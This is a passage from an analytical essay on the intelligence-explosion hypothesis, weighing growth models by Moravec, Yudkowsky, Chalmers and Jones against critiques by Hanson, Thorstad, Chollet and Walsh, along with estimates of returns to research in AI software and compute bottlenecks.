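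He therefore weakened it and found, to his surprise, that the infinity was hard to remove. The infinity survived when he replaced W in the exponent with its square root, and even with its fourth root. When computer power was proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential. But if both the power of each computer and the number of computers are proportional to knowledge, then V = W² and the infinity returns.

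Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced all this with one equation, dx/dt = x^p, in which x starts at 1. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is even slightly greater than 1, x reaches infinity at t = 1/(p − 1). For a technology that initially doubles every two years, x reaches infinity after about 3 years if p = 2, 29 years if p = 1.1 and 289 years if p = 1.01. With p = 1.01, x would be only about 1.7 times as large after 29 years as under exponential growth.

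Moravec also tried equations between these cases. When dx/dt = x(1 + ln x), x grows as a double exponential, which is enormously fast but finite at every date. If the term in brackets is squared, x again becomes infinite in a finite time.

The result is mathematically correct, but it makes the infinity less interesting, because two technologies could be practically indistinguishable for decades even if only one of their equations leads to infinity. Forecasters can more usefully estimate how quickly doubling times will shrink over the next ten or twenty years, before a delay or shortage the equation leaves out becomes important.

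### Using fast computers and running on them

Engineers already use computers to design faster computers, yet no runaway has started. Sullivan (1998) raised this point against Yudkowsky's essay, which described past progress as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". But programs that lay out a chip and simulate it before anyone builds it are a large enhancement. Engineers use each generation of chips to design a faster one, so on this view the feedback is decades old, and Moore's law already includes its effect.

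Yudkowsky (2008) later answered with a thought experiment in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He asked what would happen if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, or if they were given sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that the doubling time would change from 18 months to 19 with the older computers, or to 17 with the newer ones. He concluded that computing power was not what limited the engineers' pace, and that the feedback was weak. One reader replied that nobody could simulate the newest chips on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky thought clusters of old machines could do it, at a cost Intel would hardly notice, but he admitted that he didn't know how much computing the engineers used to simulate the physics of new chip technologies.

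Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers, along with everyone else in the economy, are "uploads", human minds running as software on the chips that their own factories make. If they move to chips six doublings faster, everything they do happens 64 times as fast. If y is the subjective time that has passed and computing speed is e^y, then dy/dt = e^y. This is Moravec's second case, in which computing speed reaches infinity at a finite date. To get this result, Yudkowsky assumed that robots speed up with the chips, which removes the factory delay, and he said plainly that none of it was realistic.

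His example also shows why a temporary obstacle might not matter much to such a civilisation. If it needed ten subjective years of thought and experiment to get past a stall in chip technology, then at a thousand times human speed the stall would last less than four days in the outside world. This works only if the experiments speed up too. Hanson objected in the comments that the model was "extremely stark" and left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

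Hanson also made a historical argument in the September 1998 debate on the Extropians' list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He took Vernor Vinge to be claiming that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while human brains ran at the same speed. Over the last century, he said, computers had become vastly faster, but progress had hardly sped up.

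Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that the world might have had too little computing power to make a difference. Progress might follow if the total grew to thousands and then millions of times that of all human brains, and if computers had methods of solving problems as good as people's. Hanson answered that even then, computing power growing at its usual rate would give a doubling time of perhaps two years. He doubted that this was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind.

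Hanson's history is evidence against a simple link between processor speed and progress, and I think it supports Yudkowsky's distinction more than it undermines it. A faster tool speeds up only its own part of a job. If people do the rest at their usual speed, they soon become the slowest part, and improving the tool further makes little difference. The hardware argument is about what happens when no part of the job is done at human speed, which never happened in the twentieth century.

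### How Vinge thought it could fail

Vinge expected the runaway, but he also described how it might fail. The main way he gave in 1993 was that hardware would level off if nobody managed to automate its design. In terms of the models, the computers never join the research community, so the feedback never begins, and the human designers have more and more work as chips become more complicated.

His other case was the half-joking suggestion that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". He gave no way to measure effectiveness, but the halving example can still illustrate the idea. Suppose each doubling of hardware adds one unit to the designers' effectiveness, so that they work at 1, 2, 3 and 4 times human effectiveness instead of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The doublings then take 2, 1, ⅔ and ½ years, and the total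 time grows without limit as they continue.

This removes the infinity but keeps most of the speedup. Ten doublings take 5.9 years instead of 4, and twenty take 7.2 years, compared with 40 at the old pace. Once machines did all of the design, Murphy's Counterpoint alone would therefore not produce Vinge's levelling-off. It would do so only if it also kept software from ever becoming good enough to take over the design work, or if each doubling took more effort than the last.

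In the 1998 debate that Finney and colleagues preserve, Vinge ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff first. His second was that there would be no singularity at all, because people never get beyond ordinary software engineering and "fail to manage complexity". He ranked both of the gentler routes to superhuman intelligence on his list below that.

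### Three loops in place of one

The older models treat "faster computers" as a single product. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, divides the process into three feedback loops with very different delays.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training algorithms, data and other techniques that need no new chips | About three months to train a new leading model |
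| Chip technology | The quality of chips, through the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make a large stock of chips |
| Chip production | The quantity of chips, through robots that build and run factories | Years to build a new chip factory |

More or better chips improve AI even if the software stays the same. Developers can use them to train larger models and to run more copies of an existing model, which is like hiring more researchers.

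Better chip technology takes time to have an effect, mostly because factories must make enough of the new chips. They can begin making a new design within weeks, but the first few chips make little difference while most chips in use are old. Davidson and colleagues use NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about every 12 months, to estimate how long it takes to replace the existing stock. If the number of chips doubles at the same rate, it takes about a year to make as many as already exist. Developers could shorten the delay by using a larger share of the new chips for their most advanced models.

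Solomonoff, Moravec and Yudkowsky wrote mainly about chip technology. Solomonoff's steady purchases also require chip production, but he assumed somebody would make the machines. None of their models separates out the software loop, which needs no factory. Training runs still slow that loop. If every doubling of ability needed a new three-month run, ability could grow at most sixteenfold in a year. But developers can make some improvements to a finished model much faster, such as by fine-tuning it on extra examples. Delays also limit how often improvements arrive, but not their size. Davidson and colleagues think a sudden explosion requires both short delays and large gains per round.

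They expect AI to take over the work in the order shown in the table. AI companies have direct access to their own software work and can generate the data needed to automate it. In chip design, individual specialists at other companies hold much of the knowledge and pass it on to apprentices, and testing new hardware requires physical experiments. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has advanced slowly.

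The software loop alone might be strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion, which would probably be the most sudden kind. If it were too weak, the software and chip technology loops together might still cause one, or it might take all three loops. An explosion that needed more loops would take longer to develop. So even if the software loop faded after a year, an explosion could still follow, though people would have more time to react.

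### What AI does in chip design

The chip technology loop already exists in a weak form. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a system later named AlphaChip could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, with results that matched or beat those of human engineers. The system learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and receives a score for the results. Google has used it for several generations of its AI chips, the TPUs.

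Other chip-design researchers disputed how good the method was. A group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt it as well as it could and reported in 2023 that older methods, including simulated annealing, usually did better in its tests. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. The Google team replied that the group had not first trained the system on other chips, which was central to the method, and had given it much less computing power. The reply weakens the test, but it does not show how AlphaChip compares with the best commercial software on designs that outsiders can check. Arranging blocks is also only one stage of designing a chip, and saving six hours there does not reduce the time needed to manufacture it.

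In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to programs, tests the results automatically and builds on the best ones. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and Google's engineers accepted the simplification after checking that the circuit still worked. It also sped up a kernel, a small program that runs a basic operation on a chip, by 23 per cent. The faster kernel cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by one per cent.

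This is a real case of the feedback, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, but cutting one per cent from a three-month training run saves less than a day.

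## When does self-improvement accelerate, and when does it fade?

AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by one per cent, but nobody could tell from that first saving whether later ones would be as large. If every round of improvement cut the training time by another one per cent, the time would halve after 69 rounds. If each round saved only half as much as the one before, the total saving would never reach two per cent.

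Economists have an equation for how technology builds on itself. If AI does the research, the equation gives an exact condition for growth to accelerate. Most arguments about the intelligence explosion concern one of the equation's terms.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in this form in 1995:

dA/dt = c·A^φ·L^λ

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research effort, dA/dt is the speed at which technology improves, and c is a constant that scales that speed.

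The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing technology affects further progress. If φ is 1, a fixed team of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0, the team adds the same amount every year, so the percentage growth rate falls as technology improves. If φ is 0.5, the percentage growth rate halves each time technology quadruples.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, λ is probably lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work. At λ = 0.5, doubling the team speeds up progress by only 41 per cent.

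While people do the research, research effort L depends mostly on budgets and on how many people become scientists. If L keeps doubling at regular intervals, technology A eventually grows exponentially, even when φ is well below 1. For the growth rate to stay constant, A^(1−φ) must grow in proportion to L^λ, so technology doubles λ/(1−φ) times each time effort doubles. This ratio is the returns to research, r. When effort grows steadily, cumulative effort doubles at the same intervals, so r is also the number of times technology doubles when cumulative effort doubles.

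Now suppose that AI supplies the effort. Let A be the quality of AI, and assume that AI which is twice as good does twice as much effective research. With suitable units L equals A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = c·A^(φ+λ)

This is Moravec's equation with his single exponent p split into two parts, φ and λ. If A starts at 1 and φ + λ is not 1, the solution is A = [1 − (φ + λ − 1)·c·t]^(−1/(φ+λ−1)). If the sum is 1, it is A = e^(ct). The table uses c = 1 per year.

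| Time | φ + λ = 1.5 | φ + λ = 1 | φ + λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 4 | 2.7 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 years | 16 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 1.9 years | 400 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 2 years | infinite | 7.4 | 4 |
| 10 years | no value | about 22,000 | 36 |

Growth is hyperbolic when φ + λ is above 1, exponential when it equals 1, and slower than exponential when it is below 1. Each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the previous one if the sum is 1.5, and about 1.4 times as long if it is 0.5. Growth fades in the second case, but A still increases without limit.

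The same condition can be written with r = λ/(1 − φ). If φ is below 1, then φ + λ is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. When AI doubles in quality, research effort doubles too, which eventually brings r further doublings in quality. Above r = 1, each doubling therefore leads to more than one further doubling. If φ is 1 or more, the ratio is no longer meaningful, but growth is hyperbolic for any λ above zero.

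All of this depends on L rising in proportion to A. If doubling the quality of AI raised effective research effort by less than a factor of two, φ and λ would have to be higher to reach the threshold.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers reached the same question without a growth equation. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) rebuilt Good's argument as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion could say which premise was wrong. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

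1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

He allowed plenty of time, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Each line of the argument also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. The definition does not cover everything that could prevent a singularity, because that would make the argument trivially true.

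To support the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligence. Having children reliably creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because if a learning algorithm produced a human-level system, researchers could probably improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers thought that even a non-extendible method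 would help people find an extendible one, for instance by letting emulated brains work on the problem at high speed.

The third premise contains Good's feedback. Suppose people create a system ten per cent more intelligent than themselves, which creates a system ten per cent more intelligent again, and so on. After 49 generations, the latest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first. This result depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the total improvement is only about 21 per cent, even over infinitely many generations.

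The thesis needs to hold only for one type of system that can build more of its own type, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. This makes the argument much harder to refute, because showing that the gains must eventually end does not show that they will end before the systems reach superintelligence.

The proportionality thesis also sets no timescale. If every generation takes the same time, growth is exponential, as in the middle column of the table. Growth becomes hyperbolic only if the generations get shorter fast enough. Chalmers therefore separated the intelligence explosion from the "speed explosion" of the four-year example, and argued that either could happen without the other. He justified "soon after" by adding the premise that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the human brain.

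Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption, and said that arguing it might fail was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses, and in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) expressed mild disappointment that none of them had concentrated on the thesis.

### Returns on reinvestment

Eliezer Yudkowsky did concentrate on it, though he sided with Chalmers. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) described the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much extra thinking ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He again compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, this time using figures from the first artificial one, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

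When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The number k is the average number of neutrons each neutron leads to in the next round. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes.

The reaction grew slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late, from the breakdown of the fission products. Without these late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. A k barely above 1 can therefore mean a manageable reaction or a disaster, depending on how long each round takes.

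In the "intelligence fizzle", one of three possibilities Yudkowsky sketched for AI, k is below 1 because most interesting problems need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance. He modeled the return on w units of work as log(w). If w is 1,000, the return is about 6.908 units. Reinvesting it raises the return to about 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing. Progress fades more here than in the growth equation with r below 1, where it slows but has no upper limit.

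In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and on this view AI will gradually take over the work and raise the growth rate without a sudden runaway. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Robin Hanson but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description.

Past exponential growth is weak evidence that the returns are close to the threshold. When people do the research and their number grows steadily, the growth equation gives exponential growth for any φ below 1. An economy with an r of 0.5 and one with an r of 3 could both have grown exponentially for the last century. They would behave differently only once technology started to supply its own researchers.

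The third possibility, in which k is well above 1, is the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's argument for it starts from human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more effort. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself.

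Yudkowsky himself called this version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection and engineering also find designs in very different ways, so a step that was easy for one may be hard for the other. His second point is sounder because it identifies a kind of reinvestment that is untested in human history, but this also means we cannot use that history to estimate how much improvement it would produce.

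### Ideas that get harder to find

The most thorough attack on the exponents is *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), which compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The fish in shallow water bite easily and are caught first, and the ones left are deeper and more cautious. Researchers also make the easy discoveries first, so the remaining ones are harder.

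There is good evidence that discoveries get harder to make as a field advances. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research dropped eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because companies put in far more labour and capital. Replacing human researchers with machines would not make the remaining discoveries easier.

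In the growth equation, all this is evidence that φ is below 1, but φ + λ could still be above 1. If φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, ideas get steadily harder to find, yet r is 1.2 and growth is hyperbolic because research effort rises fast enough to compensate. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and growth fades. Everyone in the dispute can accept the fishing analogy, and Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include the effect it describes.

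His semiconductor example counts against him, at least on its own terms. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled more than twenty times under Moore's law, so r for transistor counts was about 5. That figure strongly favors an explosion, although doubling the number of transistors does not double a computer's ability to do research.

Thorstad's better reply is that diminishing returns compound over many rounds of self-improvement. The equation already accounts for this if its exponents are fixed, but they may change. If φ falls as the easier discoveries run out, r could start at 2 and later drop below 1, so progress would accelerate before it faded. It then matters how much AI improves before progress slows. Ten doublings would make AI about a thousand times better by whatever measure A represents, so a slowdown after that would be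 little reassurance.

Thorstad also criticises how Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, arrived at hyperbolic growth. Bostrom calculated the rate of improvement by dividing "optimization power", the design effort applied to a system, by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement requires. If optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. In one example, Bostrom assumed instead that recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles. In that model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

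Bostrom based the assumption on historical progress, supposing that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months. This amounts to setting φ to 1 in the growth equation. Thorstad correctly objects that the effort was far from constant. His objection removes Bostrom's reason for the 18-month figure, but whether an explosion still follows depends on how far φ falls and on λ.

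Chalmers offers even less support for the proportionality thesis. He pointed out that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. And Turing was arguably a far better designer than everyone else. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only over a limited range, but one example doesn't show that it does.

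### The complexity brake

In *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a related objection to Ray Kurzweil's prediction that the singularity would arrive in 2045. In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they argued that the more deeply scientists look into a natural system, the more specialised their knowledge and the more complicated their theories must become. They called this the complexity brake. They expected the human brain to be an extreme case, because evolution had shaped each of its structures for a particular purpose, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors.

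AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* outlines the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. According to this argument, understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively, but the complexity brake slows it down.

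A week later, Kurzweil complained in *Kurzweil responds* (2011) that Allen had apparently not read his book and had cited only a 2001 essay. His more substantial argument was that the genome, which contains the brain's design, is far too small to specify every structure in the brain separately. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain. He concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns, which engineers could copy without describing every connection. He also denied that software lags behind hardware, citing an optimisation problem for which better algorithms had brought a 43,000-fold speedup in 15 years, compared with a thousandfold speedup from faster processors.

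Kurzweil's calculation is a good answer to the claim that every structure is unique, but a poor estimate of how hard the brain is to understand. A short program can produce behaviour that takes years to work out, and the genome depends on living cells, which a compressed file does not contain. The speedup is impressive, but it came from one kind of problem, which people already knew how to state exactly.

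The complexity brake matters less than Allen and Greaves expected, because researchers built the AI systems of the 2020s mostly from scratch, training large networks on data without a detailed understanding of the brain or of the networks themselves. As an objection to the feedback itself, the brake is another reason to think that φ is below 1. It also counts against the 2045 date, but that objection concerns speed. Chalmers allowed centuries for his first premise, so he could accept the objection about speed without changing his argument.

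### Bottlenecks and slow clocks

Growth can also slow because one part of the process does not speed up, as in the four-year example once it included a factory. Thorstad points out that better AI hardware needs electricity, minerals and equipment, and that slow progress in any one of these could hold up the rest.

A strict bottleneck does change the outcome. If φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, so that their sum is 1.5, and research effort cannot rise above ten times its starting level, AI reaches that limit after about 1.4 years. From then on, effort is constant and the shape of growth depends only on φ, which makes it slower than exponential. At two years, when the unrestricted model reaches infinity, A is 40. The bottleneck therefore makes growth fade instead of explode, but only after AI has become many times better than it was at the start.

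The limit may not be strict, because engineers often get past a slow step by finding a method that doesn't need it. Someone looking for a name in an unsorted list of a million may have to check every one, but if the list is sorted, about twenty comparisons are enough, even if each comparison takes just as long. This argument is stronger for software than for hardware, because nobody knows how to avoid the time it takes to pour concrete for a chip factory.

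Other obstacles affect only the speed. If experiments are twice as expensive at every level of technology, c might be half as large, which would move the infinity in the first column of the table from year 2 to year 4. The threshold is the same for any positive value of c. A fixed delay in each round, however, removes the infinity, as the factory did.

People arguing about particular dates can easily overlook this distinction. Evidence that the explosion would take thirty years instead of three would be important, especially for anyone hoping to prepare for it, but it wouldn't show that the feedback is too weak to cause an explosion.

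### Is there one scale to climb?

The growth equation treats A as a number, but many critics deny that intelligence is a number. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence is always situational. A mind solves problems with a particular body and environment, using tools and knowledge from its civilisation. A better brain in the same surroundings soon reaches their limits. He pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs seldom have exceptional achievements, and that no human has ever designed anything more intelligent than a human. In his view, only civilisation as a whole improves itself, and it does so gradually.

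The claim about scales is the easier of the two to answer. Chalmers had already restated his argument without the word "intelligence". It needs only some ability G for which greater ability brings a proportionately greater ability to create systems with G. Programming might be one, in which case an AI could be hopeless at hunting, parenting and diplomacy and still write better AI programs. Chollet himself later proposed a measure of intelligence. His 2019 definition, which Thorstad mentions, is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a given range of tasks, allowing for what it already knows and how much experience it has had. So one can deny that any mind is good at everything and still compare minds over a stated range of tasks.

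If G in the restated argument is programming ability, an explosion in G is interesting only if other abilities rise with it, such as the ability to do science or win wars. Chalmers called a failure of other abilities to rise with G a "correlation obstacle", and he regarded the strength of the correlations as an open question. He also noted that the link can be indirect, because a system that designs extremely well but is not a good scientist may be able to design a system that is.

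Chollet's claim about surroundings is more damaging, because it can be restated as a claim about the exponent. If research depends on laboratories, data and colleagues as well as on the quality of the AI, doubling the quality may not double the effective effort. If φ is 0.7, λ is 0.5 and effort doubles with quality, the sum is 1.2. If effort rises only with the square root of quality, the contribution of λ halves to 0.25 and the sum drops to 0.95. Yudkowsky replied to the essay later in 2017 by comparing people with chimpanzees. The two species lived on the same planet, and a difference in brains was enough for one of them to build the civilisation that Chollet credits with most of human intelligence. That is a fair reply to the idea that surroundings set a fixed ceiling, although it took people tens of thousands of years to build that civilisation.

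In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, distinguished being intelligent enough to do a task from being able to improve one's intelligence at that task. A program may play chess better than any person and still be unable to write a better chess program. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine rules this problem out by including the ability to design machines, but researchers would have to test any real system for that ability separately.

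Walsh also argued that some problems grow in difficulty too fast for more computing to help much. If each extra item in a scheduling problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Self-improvement would fizzle in Yudkowsky's sense for the same reason if finding a better AI design were this kind of problem and an approximate answer were useless. But engineers rarely need the best possible design, and one better than last year's is enough for self-improvement to continue.

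Thorstad supports the measurement objection with evidence from chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. He also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would call the 2022 computers 33 million times more intelligent.

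Whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. A 200-point lead gives a player odds of about three to one, and a 400-point lead gives ten to one. If a program gains 200 points every few years, its rating rises linearly while its odds of beating any given earlier version grow exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that rises exponentially, and winning odds would qualify. But nobody has shown that winning odds are a better measure of intelligence than ratings, and defenders of the intelligence explosion need a measure that predicts how well a system does AI research.

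Chalmers saw this problem too. For any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails, so he restricted the argument to measures that match people's intuitive idea of intelligence. A logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line, but a quantity that reached infinity in year 2 would still do so in year 2. Replacing A with its square doesn't move the threshold either, since a sum of 1.5 becomes 1.25 and stays above 1. The choice of scale can make steady growth look fast or slow, but it doesn't affect whether an AI design team finishes its next project sooner than its last.

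### Who has to prove what?

Chalmers argues that opponents should say exactly where the argument fails, whether in the feedback, in the correlations between abilities or in some obstacle (a "defeater"), and that proponents should show that there is no such failure. He thinks the structural objections are real but that, at first sight, the case for an explosion survives them. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely, since people or machines might choose not to continue. A successful ban, for example, would prevent an explosion without lowering r.

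Thorstad thinks advocates of sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth must support it with strong evidence, because he considers it an extraordinary claim, meaning one that was improbable before anyone looked at the evidence. In the abstract of his 2022 working paper, also titled *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he described the growth assumptions as "implausible". In the published version he calls them "undersupported", which fits his arguments better. He shows that Chalmers and Bostrom did not establish their growth assumptions, and he gives reasons for expecting growth to slow, but he does not calculate whether it would slow enough to bring r below 1.

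The claim that r is above 1 at some moment is modest, and the semiconductor figures show that such a value can occur. Thorstad's demand seems reasonable for the much stronger claim that r stays above 1 while AI improves by a factor of a thousand. But anyone who confidently predicts that growth will fade also needs a value for r, so sceptics have some of the burden of proof too.

Yudkowsky asked both sides to write down their return curves and say which ones were already ruled out by the historical record. Anyone who expects self-improvement to fizzle would have to explain how evolution and science got as far as they did, while anyone who expects an explosion would have to explain why earlier feedback, such as engineers using computers to design chips, did not run away. Those who expect an explosion can answer that people still did much of the work. That answer becomes harder to defend as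 machines take over more of the research, because a loop with r well above 1 should then begin to shorten the doubling times.

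## How strong is the feedback in practice?

The longest records of returns to research come from fields in which people did almost all of the work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher pay would not count as extra effort. In every case they studied, effort had risen and research productivity had fallen. Thorstad's eighteenfold figure for semiconductors comes from this paper and means that research productivity in that field halved about every ten years.

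Semiconductors are one of the milder cases. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had grown about 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen about 41-fold. Their estimates correspond to an r of about 0.3 for the economy, compared with about 5 for the number of transistors on a chip. The two values are on opposite sides of the threshold, so determining which side AI research is on requires data from AI research itself, not just a general law that ideas get harder to find.

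### Returns to research in AI software

Software technology is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of ability. If a new training method reaches last year's results with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, by 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700.

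Two papers from Forethought estimate r from figures of this kind. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argued that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does the research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They ran a simulation over this range and estimated about a 60 per cent chance that full automation of AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten.

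The two estimates are not independent, since both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 work by Besiroglu and colleagues. A LessWrong commenter on Davidson and Houlden's paper also objected that half the inputs to one key estimate, the initial speed-up from automation, were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The commenter worried that the formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence, and that seems a fair concern about the 60 per cent figure.

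Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published its own estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found substantial probability above 1, but the ranges also included values below 1. They stressed that the estimates rely on very imperfect measures of research input and output.

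When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of both rates. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 2.5-fold or threefold for large ones. One estimate for the whole development process is tenfold a year. As for research effort, the staff of the leading companies has doubled or tripled each year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The table gives r for some combinations of these estimates and shows how much the imperfections matter.

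| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The rows cover different parts of AI development, so they are not equally good estimates of r. Still, depending on which published figures are used, r can be 0.4 or 3.3, a spread that covers nearly all of Davidson and Houlden's range. More data of the same kind, collected from outside the companies, will not narrow this spread much. The companies know how many researchers they employ and how much computing each project uses, but mostly do not publish these figures.

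### Do experiments need more chips?

In a software-only runaway, the number of chips stays roughly fixed, but research still depends on experiments that run on those chips. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its 2024 research computing for the final training runs of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training that never became part of a public product.

Suppose researchers account for a third of the value of research inputs and computing for the other two thirds. (Another Epoch study put salaries at around a third of the cost of developing leading models.) The table shows how much faster research would go with many more researchers but no more computing, under three assumptions about how well one can replace the other.

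| How well researchers replace computing | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 4 times as fast | 334 times | No limit |
| Moderately (the exponents are 1/3 and 2/3) | 2.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| Poorly (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

In the last row, a million brilliant artificial researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Even in the middle row, doubling the effective number of researchers raises research effort by only a third of a doubling, so r would have to exceed 3 for the loop to run away.

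Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If a method halves that computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. In the middle row, effective experiments would then double along with effective researchers, and the threshold for r would fall back to 1.

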